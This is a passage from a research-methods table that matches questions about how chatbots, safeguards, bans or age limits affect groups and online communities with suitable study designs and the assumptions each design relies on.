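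| How does it affect a whole group? | Permission to assign many separate groups | Cluster-randomised trial | Little passes between groups |
| How much reaches members who did not get it? | Permission to assign groups and individuals within them | Two-stage trial | Little passes between groups, and each has enough members without the safeguard |
| What happens when a product or safeguard arrives? | Arrival dates that differ between places, and surveys from before and after | Difference-in-differences, with a random order if possible | The places would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
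| What did a sudden update, ban or age limit do? | Repeated measurements from long before the change, and a comparison group | Interrupted time series | Nothing else changed at the same time, and the same kinds of people kept answering or posting |
| Do others respond when one member's experience changes? | Permission to assign individual members and follow the replies | Field experiment like that of Oda and colleagues | Members in different conditions rarely meet |
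| Is chatbot use more common in groups with more disordered eating? | One survey or a collection of public posts | Descriptive study | The evaluator makes no claim about cause |
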